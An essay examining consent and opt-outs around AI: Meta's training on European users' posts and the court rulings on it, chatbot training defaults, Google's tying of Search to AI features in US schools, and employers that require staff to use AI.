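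An emergency ruling is provisional. The judges asked only whether Meta's account was more likely right than wrong, and they could not refer questions to the EU's Court of Justice. The law firm Loschelder (2025) notes that no further appeal was possible. Pesch criticises the court for giving so much weight to the DPC's statement, a single page without legal reasoning that appeared the night before the hearing. Two people who attended the hearing told her that the Hamburg regulator had voiced serious concerns in court and announced an urgent procedure to stop Meta in Germany. He dropped the procedure after the judgment, in favour of a consistent European position.

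Pesch grants that Meta gave users more say than its rivals did, since X users mostly learned from a viral post that X's owner was training the chatbot Grok on their tweets. According to the *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026), the Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry into X over that training.

A Dutch foundation tried again in June 2025, this time before a court in Schleswig-Holstein. In August the judges dismissed its application as no longer urgent because Meta had been training for weeks. In practice, anyone who wanted a court to stop the training before it began had six weeks to act, between the announcement and 27 May. A full trial can examine the law more thoroughly, but it takes place after the posts have been used to train the model.

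noyb had sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter in May and threatened an injunction that, according to Reuters' *Advocacy group threatens Meta with injunction over use of EU data* (2025), could lead to damages claims in the billions of euros. In August 2025 it was still considering a class action. No court seems to have given a full ruling on the training since then.

### Who saw the notice

The Cologne judges relied on documents showing what Meta had sent to users, but these don't show how many people noticed. The best evidence on that comes from a survey of 1,000 Meta users in Germany, which noyb, an opponent of Meta, commissioned from the Gallup Institute and published in August 2025.

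According to noyb's *Only 7% of users want Meta to use their personal data* (2025), 73% of users had heard of the plan, but only 40% of Instagram users remembered the notice in the app and 39% of Facebook users remembered the email. Many had probably learned of it from the news or other people. Among people aged 16 to 30, 21% remembered Meta informing them, compared with 48% of those over 60.

People forget notices they have seen, so Meta may have reached more users than these figures suggest. noyb also goes too far when it projects the German result onto 274 million users across the EU, since many of them live in countries with more or less press coverage. Only 7% wanted Meta to use their data, but some of the other 93% were presumably indifferent rather than opposed. Even so, a large minority did not know that there was anything to refuse.

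Neither Meta nor the DPC appears to have published how many people objected, so it is unclear how far objections fell short of the opposition that noyb found.

Meta's procedure meets Simmons's conditions for treating silence as consent much better than the EU's copyright exception does. Users had a definite period with a known end in which to object, a form that most people could complete, and no penalty, because objectors kept their accounts and everything in them. The procedure fails the first condition for the quarter or so of users who had heard nothing about it. If someone read the email, understood it and did nothing for six weeks, their silence comes fairly close to agreement, at least about their own posts.

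Users could still object after 26 May, but it is unclear how much that achieved. *Missed the meta AI deadline?*, an advice page from the university RPTU, reports the consumer organisation's view that a late objection covers only new content and leaves older posts available for training. The Hamburg authority says that an objection is effective for future training but cannot undo past training. Meta told the Cologne judges that it would leave such data out of later training rounds, so that its influence would gradually fade. If Meta does this, the Hamburg authority's view is more accurate.

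Users in the United States have no such form. For *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object*, Cole (2026), a journalist at 404 Media, checked the privacy settings in October 2026 from an American address and a simulated London one. The option appeared only under the London address, where it led to an error page, possibly because the account was American. British and European users reported that Meta had accepted their objections after asking for a reason.

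### A guest in someone else's photo

Suppose Marta has never had an account on any of Meta's services. A friend posts a public picture of a birthday party with the caption "So good to see Marta back on her feet after chemo". The picture and the caption are both the kind of content Meta said it would use.

Marta receives no notice, because Meta sent its notices to users, and she cannot use the friend's objection form. The friend can object or make the post private, and Marta can ask for that if she finds out in time. But another guest may have posted a similar picture, and she would have to ask that guest too. If her daughter's kindergarten puts a photo of a summer party on its public page, nobody can object through the form, since Meta does not offer it for the accounts of schools, kindergartens and companies.

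The Cologne judges acknowledged that people in Marta's position cannot prevent the use if the account holder does nothing. They allowed the training anyway because they thought the harm to any one person was likely to be slight. Meta removes some identifying details, and a fact that appears once in an enormous dataset is unlikely to reappear in a model's answers.

The caption is also a problem because it reveals something about Marta's health. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of health data, with a few exceptions, including one for information that people have manifestly made public about themselves. The judges held that this exception could not apply to Marta, because people can waive the protection only for themselves. Simmons puts the same limit on consent.

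The judges decided that, for untargeted AI training, the prohibition takes effect only when the person concerned asks for their data to be removed from the post or the training set. They drew on an earlier EU ruling about search engines and acknowledged that a full trial might have to refer the point to the Court of Justice. Marta therefore gets no notice, and to opt out she has to discover a picture on a network she does not use, guess that Meta might train on it, and write to the company before it does.

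The comparison with search engines is imperfect because a person can search for their own name and ask the company to remove what comes up, but Marta cannot look inside a training set to see whether it contains her posts. American users who have sued Meta over their faces have the same problem. Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims* reports that Meta asked a judge in Illinois to dismiss their case, arguing in part that they cannot show it used their specific photos.

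The judges' estimate of the harm is plausible for one caption. It is less plausible for a village mayor or a local doctor whom hundreds of people mention, since models memorise what appears often in their training data. Pesch adds that a model may also generate false claims about real people whose data it was trained on, and that this should worry us more than accurate repetition. The court left such harms to later lawsuits.

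When Meta first announced its plans, the Hamburg data protection authority (2024) warned that the company also buys training data from outside providers. People without an account could object only afterwards, when Meta might already have used their data.

Changing the default would help Marta only indirectly. Under an opt-in rule, fewer people would let Meta train on their posts, so fewer pictures of her would end up in the training set. But the decision to opt in would still be her friend's. Marta's protection depends on what Meta does without anyone asking, such as removing names, blurring faces or leaving out captions about illness. Regulators can require and check such measures, which work equally well for people who have never heard of Meta's plans.

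### Training on conversations with chatbots

Chatbot users differ from Marta in that they usually know they are giving text to a company, though they may not know that the company trains on it. In its guide for users, the American digital rights group EFF says that many AI tools by default collect data on how people use them and try to improve the tools with it. EFF's *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026) argues that people should always be able to refuse this. EFF also cautions that turning off training does not stop the company from having access to the data.

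The companies differ in what a refusal costs. The table describes personal accounts as the companies' terms and settings stood in late 2025.

| Service | Default | What a user loses by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Training on | Nothing, and saved chats remain |
| Claude (Anthropic) | User asked, with "on" preselected | Nothing |
| Gemini (Google) | Training on | The saved history of new chats |
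| Meta AI in the EU and UK | Training on until the user objects | Nothing |
| Meta AI in the United States | Training on | No switch, so the user must stop using it |

Google's arrangement is a mild form of tying. A person who uses Gemini to plan a renovation over several months needs the chat history, and has to accept training to keep it. ChatGPT worked the same way in 2023, when OpenAI first let users refuse training but required them to turn off chat history to do so. OpenAI later separated the two settings, which suggests that the loss of history was a product choice and not a technical necessity.

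For Claude, the switch also affects how long Anthropic stores conversations. The company announced in 2025 that it would keep them for up to five years if a user allowed training, and would otherwise apply its existing 30-day rule.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not train on the conversations of companies that pay for their business products unless the customer agrees. These firms use an opt-out for individuals but an opt-in for organisations, which have lawyers and can choose a rival supplier. Asking first is therefore evidently feasible. Individuals could in principle insist on it too, but few choose a chatbot for its privacy terms. *Opt-out or consent?* (Olivato, 2024) describes a wider tendency of large technology companies to write opt-outs into their terms of service when they want training data.

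Conversations with chatbots also include information about other people. Someone who asks a chatbot how to support a sister with depression discloses the sister's illness, but only the person typing can opt out. The sister is in much the same position as Marta, except that there is no public post for her to find.

### Paying with data

A company can reply that people who object to these terms may leave. An opinion at the EU's Court of Justice now challenges a second defence, that users paid nothing for the service. In 2015 Facebook's registration page stated that the service "is and remains free", and a German consumer federation sued. The German courts disagreed with the federation, reasoning that "free" misleads only where people pay money, until the Federal Court of Justice referred the question to the EU court.

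On 19 November 2026 Advocate General Laila Medina advised the Court to rule for the federation in case C-643/25. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *A social network is not free when you pay with your data* (2026), she regards handing over personal data and agreeing to its commercial use as a form of payment, even though users also keep the data. Users give the data in return for access, and the network earns advertising revenue from it. In her view, a company may still offer a service on these terms, but may call it free only if it uses the data solely to provide the service or to comply with the law. The Court has yet to rule.

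If she is right, users who close their accounts have already given Facebook their data in exchange for the service. That is not unfair in itself. People who stop going to a restaurant don't get back what they spent on past meals, and Facebook's users had years of service. But they gave their data for advertising. When Meta began training on posts from 2012, it took a further benefit from an exchange that was long over, and users who left in 2025 did not get their data back. Users could keep their posts out of training only by objecting before 27 May.

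The opinion doesn't directly cover AI training. It concerns data that users must provide, and agree to have used commercially, to get the service. European users can refuse training and keep their accounts, so their training data is closer to a contribution that Meta takes unless they decline. American users have no opt-out form, so they give this data in exchange for the service. Marta has never used Meta's service and so isn't part of any such exchange, but Meta may still use her picture.

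In October 2026 Meta tried to introduce commercial terms that would have let it use content from websites linked to business accounts to develop and train its products. In *Meta's New Business Terms Appear to Supersede Opt-Outs for A.I. Training*, Heer (2026) found no way to refuse other than deleting the account. A newspaper that disallowed AI crawlers in its robots.txt file could have given Meta permission by keeping its Facebook page.

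Journalists and artists protested, and Meta postponed the start from 30 October to 20 November. It also removed the word "train" and limited the permission to advertising and business products. *Everyone Everywhere Hated Meta's New AI Training Terms. Now, They're On Pause* (Cole, 2026) reports that a Norwegian court then suspended the terms in a case that 180 media companies supported, and that the UK's competition authority said it would investigate. In early November Meta put the change on hold. *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service* (Tameez, 2026) describes the delay as indefinite, and the old terms still apply. None of the media companies had to give up Facebook, which few could have afforded to do on their own.

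## Google Search in American schools: accept AI or lose the search engine

In November 2026 Google gave American schools a choice like the one Meta had tried to give media companies a few weeks earlier. From early 2027, pupils will be able to use Google Search on their school accounts only if the school accepts AI features in the results. An administrator makes this choice for every pupil in the district, including those who would have chosen differently.

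### How the policy changed

In 2025 Google kept its Gemini chatbot off for teenage pupils until an administrator turned it on, according to Google's *How we're working to keep students safe in the AI age*. In August 2026 Google opened Gemini to pupils of all ages inside Google Classroom, the platform many schools use to set and collect work. Before then, only students aged 18 or over could use it there.

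*Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students* (Jiang, 2026) explains that the new tab appeared only in districts that had already given pupils the Gemini app or a related tool, Gemini Notebook. Nothing changed in districts that had switched Gemini off. In the other districts, Google in effect treated approval of one product as approval of another. Google had announced the plan in June and said this gave schools time to prepare, but the principal of an Ohio high school learned of it from a news story. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for children, said the rollout "defaults to adoption rather than permission".

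In September the country's two largest school districts, New York City and Los Angeles, announced one-year moratoriums on pupils' use of generative AI. New York's covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's covers all pupils on school devices. Both districts kept Google Search.

On 3 November Google announced new controls in *Designing responsible AI for learning* (2026), a post by Chris Phillips, its vice president for education. Gemini, Gemini Notebook, Gemini in Classroom and Google Search would be off for pupils' school accounts until administrators turned them on. Google explained that it had listened to schools, teachers, researchers and policymakers, and that "schools should have control over AI in their classrooms" (quoted in Schwartz, 2026, *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools*).

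Phillips told The New York Times that pupils at schools that ban AI would lose Search and see a message that it was unavailable, because "Search and AI are deeply integrated" (McNeal, 2026, *Google is making it harder for schools to say no to AI*).

After widespread criticism, Google said later the same day that administrators could turn on Gemini, Gemini Notebook and Search independently. Google told Ars Technica that its policy had not changed, according to *Google clarifies school AI policy, but dispute over student searches remains* (2026), although many people took the statement for a retreat. A school can keep Search without the Gemini chatbot, but AI Overviews and AI Mode remain part of Search.

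*Accept AI or Lose Search?* (Sunny K S, 2026) describes two versions of Search planned for schools. One has the usual AI features, and the other uses Guided Learning, which leads pupils through a problem in steps instead of giving the answer.

| What a district wants from 2027 | Does Google offer it? |
|---|---|
| Search, AI answers and the Gemini chatbot | Yes |
| Search with AI answers, no Gemini chatbot | Yes |
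| Search with Guided Learning, no Gemini chatbot | Yes |
| Search with no generative AI | No |
| No Search and no AI | Yes, if the administrator does nothing |

New York and Los Angeles had been banning generative AI while using ordinary Google searches, according to a report quoted in *Google Ties Search in Schools to Gemini* (Tsai, 2026). Google won't provide that combination.

### Who protested and who acted

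New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, accused Google of using its monopoly power to force AI into public schools. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the American competition regulator, made much the same accusation, according to *Google Gemini Schools Opt-Out Now Blocks Search Access* (Mills, 2026). Melinda Person, president of the New York State United Teachers union, wrote that Google "doesn't get to hold school districts hostage".

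In *Google Forcing AI on Students Is BS*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Mir (2026) calls the policy an ultimatum and says the choice belongs to schools. Mir overstates the rollout by writing that Google had activated Gemini for 150 million pupils in August. Google uses that figure for the pupils and teachers on Classroom worldwide, and districts that had refused Gemini did not get the tab.

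Hundreds of Google employees signed a petition asking the company to let schools turn off AI features without losing Search, as Ortutay, Gecker and Mumphrey (2026) report in *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI*.

Few districts have changed anything so far. Los Angeles, which has half a million pupils, had already disabled AI Mode on their devices at the start of the school year. On 9 November it was still reviewing Google's announcement (Yu, 2026, *How will LAUSD respond to Google’s AI mandate?*). By 16 November AI Overviews had also disappeared from pupils' searches, which the district called a temporary suspension. It reportedly blocked the summaries with a third-party app (Merod, 2026, *How are schools responding to Google’s AI Search controversy?*). Fairfax County in Virginia built browser plug-ins that do the same.

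*A big fight over a little box of text* (Altavena, 2026) reports that Chicago has also resisted. New York seems to have protested without changing its search settings, and no large district appears to have switched search engines yet. The new controls don't take effect until early 2027, so districts can still wait to see whether Google gives way.

### Why an opt-in can still be a tie

A product that is off until someone turns it on looks like a standard opt-in. Google can say that it asked for permission and that a district that does nothing will get no AI. This is an improvement on August, when an administrator who missed the announcement could find the chatbot already in pupils' classrooms.

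People usually prefer opt-in rules because nothing changes for those who don't respond. A patient who ignores an invitation to join a drug trial keeps their existing treatment. But a district that ignores Google's new controls loses a search engine its pupils use every day, and can get it back only by accepting AI. An administrator who turns Search on may therefore want AI in classrooms, or may only want pupils to be able to look things up. The setting is the same either way, so Google cannot treat the number of districts that turn Search on as evidence that schools want AI.

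This is a more usual form of tying than the one publishers faced, because the school is Google's customer, not its supplier. Tying limits refusal without forbidding it, since a school may turn down the AI but then loses the search engine, which it never objected to.

Bundling two products puts pressure on customers who want the products separately when the seller has enough power over one to make them take the other. Selling shoes in pairs is not objectionable, because customers generally want both.

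American courts have considered similar questions. In *Jefferson Parish v. Hyde* (1984), a hospital required surgical patients to use one firm of anaesthetists. The Supreme Court held that surgery and anaesthesia were two products because people wanted them separately, however closely the two worked together. But it allowed the arrangement because most local patients went to other hospitals, so this one had too little power to force the firm on them.

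### Whether Search and AI are one product

Google's claim is partly true. Machine learning has helped rank its results since at least 2015, so Google hasn't had a search engine without AI for a long time. The company declared this year that "Google Search is now AI Search", according to TechRadar's *‘Search and AI are deeply integrated’*. If engineers design the page around a generated answer, an edition without it takes extra work to make, and Google has no general duty to keep supplying an old product because some customers prefer it.

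But the schools object to generated answers, which may let pupils skip the reading, and are not asking Google to remove machine learning from its rankings. There is good evidence that Search works without generated answers. Los Angeles and Fairfax County hid the summaries with outside software, and their pupils can still search. Users in the field experiment described earlier were just as satisfied without AI Overviews. They were not schoolchildren on school accounts, but the finding suggests that the results are still useful without the summary.

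Google's plans also weaken the claim. It is building a version of Search for schools in which Guided Learning replaces the open-ended chat, so it can evidently vary the AI features for these accounts. Ross (2026), a longtime advocate of educational technology, observes in *How Will Google's New AI Search Policy Affect Schools?* that the deep integration of AI into Search explains why Google bundles them, but it does not show that a search option without generative AI is technically impossible.

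A school can get what it wants by hiding the summary on pupils' screens with a filter, without Google maintaining a second search engine. Google would only need to tolerate the filter or offer a switch that does the same thing. The filter doesn't show that Google could cheaply stop producing the summary, because Google's computers may generate the text anyway.

Under the test in *Jefferson Parish*, AI answers and search results look like two products, since two of Google's largest school customers wanted one without the other. Courts have been more cautious about software. In the 2001 Microsoft case, over the bundling of a web browser with Windows, an appeals court feared that applying the same test would penalize companies for adding useful features, and said judges should weigh the benefits of integration against the harm. No court has yet applied either approach to the schools policy,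 and Sunny K S notes that the accusations against Google are political criticisms, not legal findings.

### What it would cost to switch

The other half of the test is whether Google has the power to force the tie on schools. Khan and Mamdani are right that Google dominates search, and in 2024 a federal court ruled that it had maintained its monopoly illegally. But a dominant company can force a tie on a school only if leaving is hard, and schools can use other search engines. DuckDuckGo, a smaller rival, urged schools to switch and promoted a search page without AI, according to International Business Times UK's *DuckDuckGo Urges Schools to Ditch Google* (2026).

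The only direct evidence on how hard it would be to leave Google comes from Jack Kelanic, chief information officer of the Los Angeles schools. "We can change the default search engine literally overnight," he told a board committee. Kelanic knows the district's systems, but he was speaking in public during a dispute with a supplier, when it helps to sound ready to leave. The district then blocked the summaries and kept Google, which suggests that it saw some value in staying, or at least expected some trouble in switching.

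Schools that refuse the AI would lose less than some headlines implied. Ross points out that the restriction covers Search on district-managed accounts, and that pupils and teachers would keep Classroom, Docs and Drive. Schools would not have to replace their Chromebooks, the cheap laptops that run Google's software. Ross adds that they would have to check another search engine's AI features, privacy practices and compatibility with their other systems, and that some teachers would have to adapt lessons that rely on Google. Nobody seems to have measured how long this takes. A district with half a million pupils has staff for such work, but a rural district with one technician may find it easier to accept the AI.

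Google also has something to lose if a school district leaves, unlike when a single publisher does. *Schools blocking AI from student computers will now lose access* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites an internal presentation from 2020 which said that reaching children at school wins their loyalty "early, and potentially for life". Google said at the time that the documents, released in a lawsuit, mischaracterised its work. If the presentation accurately reflects the company's thinking, a large district that threatens to switch has more bargaining power than its payments to Google would suggest.

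If Kelanic is right, Los Angeles has what Olsaretti would call an acceptable alternative, and staying with Google would be its own decision, even if it resented the terms. Los Angeles would then depend on Google much less than publishers did, since no other search engine could send them as many readers. There is too little evidence to say whether the same is true of small districts.

### Who refuses when a school refuses

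Google's defence is that schools have control, and most of its critics also want schools to decide. Suppose that one pupil in a district, Ana, wants to find sources herself, while her classmate Ben has dyslexia and finds a short summary easier than ten web pages. The district's administrator accepts or refuses AI Overviews for both pupils, and either decision overrides one of them.

The administrator's agreement is therefore not the pupils' consent, just as a father's promise does not bind his son in Locke's view. But schools choose textbooks and timetables without the agreement of each family, and few people think this is wrong. They can do so because the law authorizes them and, in most American districts, voters elect the board. A school's decision to use AI can be legitimate on the same basis if the board has discussed it and parents can challenge it. Google's switch doesn't provide that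 basis, because it only determines which district employee makes the choice.

Schools have good reasons to decide for a whole class. A teacher who sets a research exercise needs to know whether pupils will see a ready-made answer, and the only child without AI may have to do a different task. Letting each family choose would also make a district's ban pointless, because the pupils who most wanted the shortcut would be the first to ask for it.

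According to Google's guide to AI in education, administrators can enable services outside Google's core school products "with parental consent". But that consent means little if homework depends on the service, because a child whose parent refuses can't do the homework. The district then gives families the same kind of all-or-nothing choice that Google gives the district. Families have worse alternatives, since children have to attend school and changing schools over a search engine would be unreasonable. To get real consent from parents, a district would have to provide another way to do the same homework.

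Pupils who disagree with their district can also get around a ban more easily than a decision to accept AI. The Ohio principal told Jiang that nearly all his pupils already had Gemini on their smartphones. So in Los Angeles, Ben could use AI summaries at home if he has a phone. If the district had kept the summaries, Ana would see them whenever she used Google for schoolwork. This gives a divided district some reason to leave AI off, but not a decisive one, because a pupil who uses AI only at home gets no help from a teacher in using it well.

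In Los Angeles, speaking up worked faster than opting out. Members of a parents' group, Schools Beyond Screens LA, spoke at the board's AI committee on Friday 13 November, and the summaries were gone by Monday. Their campaign may not have been the only cause, since board member Kelly Gonez also attacked Google's policy at the meeting. The district had not told families about the change. The group asked parents for videos of their children's laptop screens, saw that the summaries no longer appeared, and got the district to confirm it, but did not find out how long the change would last.

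## Employers that require their staff to use AI

A pupil whose school accepts AI summaries in Google Search can still scroll past them. Many employees cannot ignore AI so easily, because their employer counts how often they use it or asks about it in their performance review. Managers who defend such rules often add that anyone is free to resign, much as the governments Hume wrote about could say that anyone was free to emigrate.

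### What employers have demanded

In March 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, sent his staff a memo calling effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation of everyone" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He wrote that they were "welcome to try" to opt out of learning the skill, but that he did not think it feasible. He promised to add questions about AI to performance reviews, and Nolan (2025) reports that teams had to prove AI could not do a job before they could hire anyone for it. Lütke announced no penalty for refusing, so staff had to guess how much a refusal would count against them.

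Brian Armstrong, who runs the American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, bought licences for two AI coding assistants and heard that it might take several quarters to get all the engineers started. According to Fortune (2025), he told them to sign up by the end of the week. Some who missed the deadline had a good reason, such as returning from a trip. Others did not, "and they got fired", as Fortune (2026) quotes him. They were fired for not signing up in time, and it's unclear whether any of them objected to AI, though an engineer who did had a few days to say so.

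*When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-documented mandate, at a Chinese medical device manufacturer given the pseudonym MedTech Corp. In March 2025 the company gave its office, sales and research staff an AI assistant that could search its technical documents and customer records. Only 14.8% tried it in the first month. The chief executive's office then ordered all of these employees, about 5,000 people, to send the assistant at least 200 queries a month. Anyone who fell short once would get a formal warning, and those who did so repeatedly would be fined 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay.

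Many employees tried the assistant for the first time after that. Among those with any usage, 12% sent exactly 200 queries in a month and 95% sent no more than 220. Usage rose sharply as each month's deadline approached. The researchers, who could read the queries, classed 31% as repeated or unrelated to work. Gong and colleagues treat this as gaming, but it can also be a quiet way of refusing, since an employee who keeps pasting in the same question obeys the rule while keeping AI out of their actual work.

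After branches complained that the target of 200 queries took too much time, headquarters lowered it to 100 in July. Some branches took the memo announcing the change as only a guideline, so 19 branches switched at once while 15 were still enforcing the old target in December. By comparing branches, the researchers estimated that the lower target cut queries by about 30%. Repeated or off-task queries made up about 90% of that drop, and monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7%. The study compares a high quota with a lower one, so it can't show whether the company would have done better with none.

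Large American technology companies have had similar trouble counting AI use. They usually count tokens, the fragments of text by which developers measure and bill it. Tilo (2026), in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*, reports that Amazon closed an internal leaderboard of AI use because of "tokenmaxxing", or running up usage to look productive. According to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive*, Amazon revised its guidelines for software engineers in October 2026 so that usage is no longer the goal, though it still expects AI to be central to their work. In November Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026) quoted a Washington Post report that some other employers still require a set number of tokens or a certain amount of time on AI platforms.

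Meta grades its employees on how well they use AI, according to eWeek's *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews* (2026). Twenty-six of them sued in July, according to Ortutay and Olson's *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers* (2026). The employees allege that Meta used token-usage dashboards, among other data, to choose about 8,000 people to lay off. All 26 had taken medical, parental or family leave, during which they could not accumulate usage. Meta says that people, not AI, made the decisions and that the claims have no merit. If the employees are right, people can lose their jobs because of a usage count without ever refusing to use AI.

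### How many workers have to use it

Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive advocacy group, paid the polling company Ipsos to survey Americans in June 2026. Ipsos' *Groundwork Collaborative Survey* (2026) covers 1,309 employed people, 39% of whom used AI at work at least a few times a month. Ipsos asked these 512 regular users whether they used it by choice or because their employer required it.

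| Answer | Share of regular users |
|---|---|
| Only because my employer requires it | 7% |
| Mostly because my employer requires it | 7% |
| A mix of both | 34% |
| Mostly because I choose to | 26% |
| Only because I choose to | 25% |

A requirement therefore played some part for 48% of regular users, or about one in five employed people. It was the main or only reason for about one in twenty employed people. The question leaves out workers who ignore a requirement and those who satisfy one by using AI less than a few times a month. The middle group (34%) is also hard to interpret, because some of its members would probably have used the tool anyway, which makes their use voluntary on Olsaretti's account.

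Pressure to use AI is more common than compulsion. SHRM, the American association of human resources managers, surveyed 5,875 workers in March and April 2026. Among entry-level and early-career staff, 45% felt pressure to use AI. Workers said the pressure came from their leaders (38%), themselves (37%) and their direct managers (36%). Only 15% said their employer used negative consequences to encourage adoption.

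People who don't use AI lose their jobs more often, but this is weak evidence that employers punish them for not using it. *Workers who don't use AI more likely to be laid off* (Revell, 2026) cites Gallup data in which 62% of laid-off workers were non-users, while only 1% gave AI or automation as the main reason for their layoff. Non-users may work in occupations where companies were cutting jobs anyway.

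### The employer's case

An employer can make a better argument from consent than Meta could for its users' posts. Its staff signed a contract, and so gave the express agreement that Locke thought most subjects never give. No contract can list every task in advance, so employees agree to follow the employer's directions within certain limits in return for pay, as the economist Ronald Coase pointed out in 1937. The employer's choice of tools falls well within those limits. Companies moved bookkeepers from ledgers to spreadsheets and draughtsmen from drawing boards to computers without asking each of them, and few people now think the companies needed to ask.

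The employer is also responsible for the results. At MedTech Corp, a salesperson preparing for a hospital visit could get a customer profile from the assistant in about 10 minutes, compared with 40 to 60 by hand. If one person insists on the slower way, colleagues take on more of the work or customers wait. People also put off learning new software even when it would help them, so low voluntary use does not prove that a tool is useless. Finally, an employee who finds the requirement intolerable can resign and owe the company nothing further.

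Most of this is convincing for most uses of AI, but less so where the instruction goes beyond what the employee can have had in mind when signing. An employee hired in 2015 accepted that the software would change, but perhaps not that the job would become correcting a system that may later replace them. Gong and colleagues list the fear of demonstrating AI's capabilities among the reasons workers hold back. The right to direct work is also a poor defence of a quota like MedTech Corp's, which set how often people should use a tool but not what for.

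### Whether the freedom to quit is enough

In *Private Government* (2017), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson rejects the last step of the employer's case. She says government exists wherever some people can give others orders backed by sanctions, so an employer governs its staff. The government is private when the people under it have no say in how it rules them and no standing to demand an explanation. Anderson thinks most American workers live under such a government during working hours, since their employers may dismiss them for almost any reason. She writes that denying this because workers can quit is like denying that Mussolini was a dictator because Italians could emigrate.

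Unlike Hume's objection that the peasant cannot really leave, Anderson's applies even to people who can. An engineer who resigned from Coinbase would have escaped Armstrong's deadline, but Armstrong would have had the same power over the engineers who stayed. Anderson accepts that the threat of resignation restrains employers, and she wants to strengthen it, for instance by banning contract clauses that stop people from joining a competitor. But she argues that workers also need enforceable rights and a voice in how their employer runs the workplace.

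In a reply printed in the same book, the economist Tyler Cowen argues that competition for workers protects them better than she thinks. A company that treats its staff badly has to pay them more or lose them, and he doubts that most companies have much power to keep people who want to leave. The comparison with Mussolini is also strained, because an employer can't imprison anyone, and an engineer in a large city may have dozens of employers within reach, whereas Italians had to leave their country to escape his rule.

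Cowen's reply works when a single company has an unpopular rule. If Coinbase alone required AI, an engineer who disliked the rule could work elsewhere, and Armstrong would lose good people for little benefit. The reply is weaker if other employers adopt the same rule.

### Ten employers

Suppose Irena translates technical manuals in a city with ten comparable employers. Each has 100 translators and hires ten new ones a year. One in ten translators at each company is unwilling to use AI, and Irena is one of them. The employers begin to require it one after another.

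| Employers that require AI | Places a refuser can go | Refusers who have to move | Vacancies a year without the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 20 | 80 |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | 50 |
| 9 | 1 | 90 | 10 |

Irena's contract lets her resign with a month's notice, however many employers require AI. If her employer is one of the first two to require it, she can probably find similar work quickly. If it is the ninth, she is one of 90 people looking for ten openings, and applicants who don't mind using AI want those jobs too. The last employer without the requirement could offer her less than she earns now.

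A requirement to use AI can spread among employers without anyone planning it. One company may adopt the rule to match a competitor's prices, another because a client wants faster delivery, and another because its new editing software has an assistant built in. Each manager can truthfully say that staff who dislike the rule can work elsewhere, but only because other employers have not yet adopted it.

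In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagines 26 women and 26 men who all want to marry, with each sex agreeing on how to rank the other. Once the other 25 couples have paired off, the lowest-ranked man and woman can marry only each other or nobody. Nozick held that they still choose voluntarily, because the others had every right to marry as they did. By this reasoning, Irena uses AI voluntarily if she stays, because the nine employers had a right to choose their tools. He may well be right that nobody has wronged her. But her alternatives are now much worse, so the ninth employer can hardly justify its rule by telling her she can go elsewhere.

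The table also shows that an option open to any one person may not be open to all of them. In a 1983 essay, the philosopher G. A. Cohen described ten people in a locked room with a key that will let out only one of them. Each is free to leave as long as the others don't. Likewise, any one of the 90 refusers could take a job at the tenth company, but 80 of them will not get one that year.

Markets can correct this to some extent. With ninety experienced translators looking for work, an employer that dropped the rule could choose among them. Whether any employer does so depends on how much AI saves. If customers will pay for translation without AI, or barely notice the difference in price, a few companies will probably specialise in it. If AI halves the cost, the tenth employer may not stay in business for long either.

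Most American workers are probably nearer the table's top row than its bottom one, since only 15% report being pressured to use AI with negative consequences. Software engineers at the largest companies may be further down. A Chinese commentary, Huxiu's *当Token成为绩效，员工被赶进新赛马场* (2026), argues that changing jobs there only means being ranked on a new employer's list.

### Refusing on grounds of conscience or duty

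Some American workers have obtained an exemption from using AI without having to leave their jobs. David Durman, an administrator at the University of Kentucky, has been a Humanist for 30 years and believes that handing decisions to AI weakens a person's moral responsibility. The university did not require staff to use AI, but Durman expected it might. In August 2026 he asked for an exemption under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which protects religious belief at work and also covers nontheistic convictions. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *As bosses push workers to use AI* that the university agreed on 25 September. Erin Maus, a software engineer and Unitarian Universalist in North Carolina, had obtained a similar exemption in May, partly on environmental grounds.

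Both employers agreed voluntarily, so neither case sets a legal precedent, as Nugent (2026) points out in *The right to not use AI at work*. But American courts have protected comparable objections. According to National Law Review, a jury awarded nearly $600,000 to an evangelical Christian who objected to his employer's hand scanner, and an appeals court upheld the award.

Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023), an employer can refuse a religious exemption only if granting it would impose substantial costs on the business. Durman's request cost the university little, because people can still do his job without AI. A company that has rebuilt its work around AI could show a much higher cost. Exemptions will probably become harder to get as more employers adopt AI, which is when people like Irena would most need them.

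The law also protects some reasons for refusing AI much better than others. Regulators distinguish religious beliefs from personal preferences and political or economic views. A worker who thinks AI makes translations worse, or that it will put colleagues out of work, has no claim under Title VII, however strongly they feel. Seyfarth, a law firm that advises employers, tells them to assume that a professed religious belief is sincere unless they have objective evidence against it. But it says they may have grounds to inquire further if an employee first complains about the learning curve and mentions religion only after hearing that the tool is compulsory. An employee who raises practical objections first, as most people would, may weaken a later religious claim.

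There is a case for limiting exemptions to religious objections, because employers could not direct work if every strong opinion earned an exemption, and because religious freedom has long had special protection. British law also protects some philosophical beliefs. In *Grainger v Nicholson* (2009), an appeal tribunal held that a belief in man-made climate change could qualify, so an objection to AI's energy use might have a chance there.

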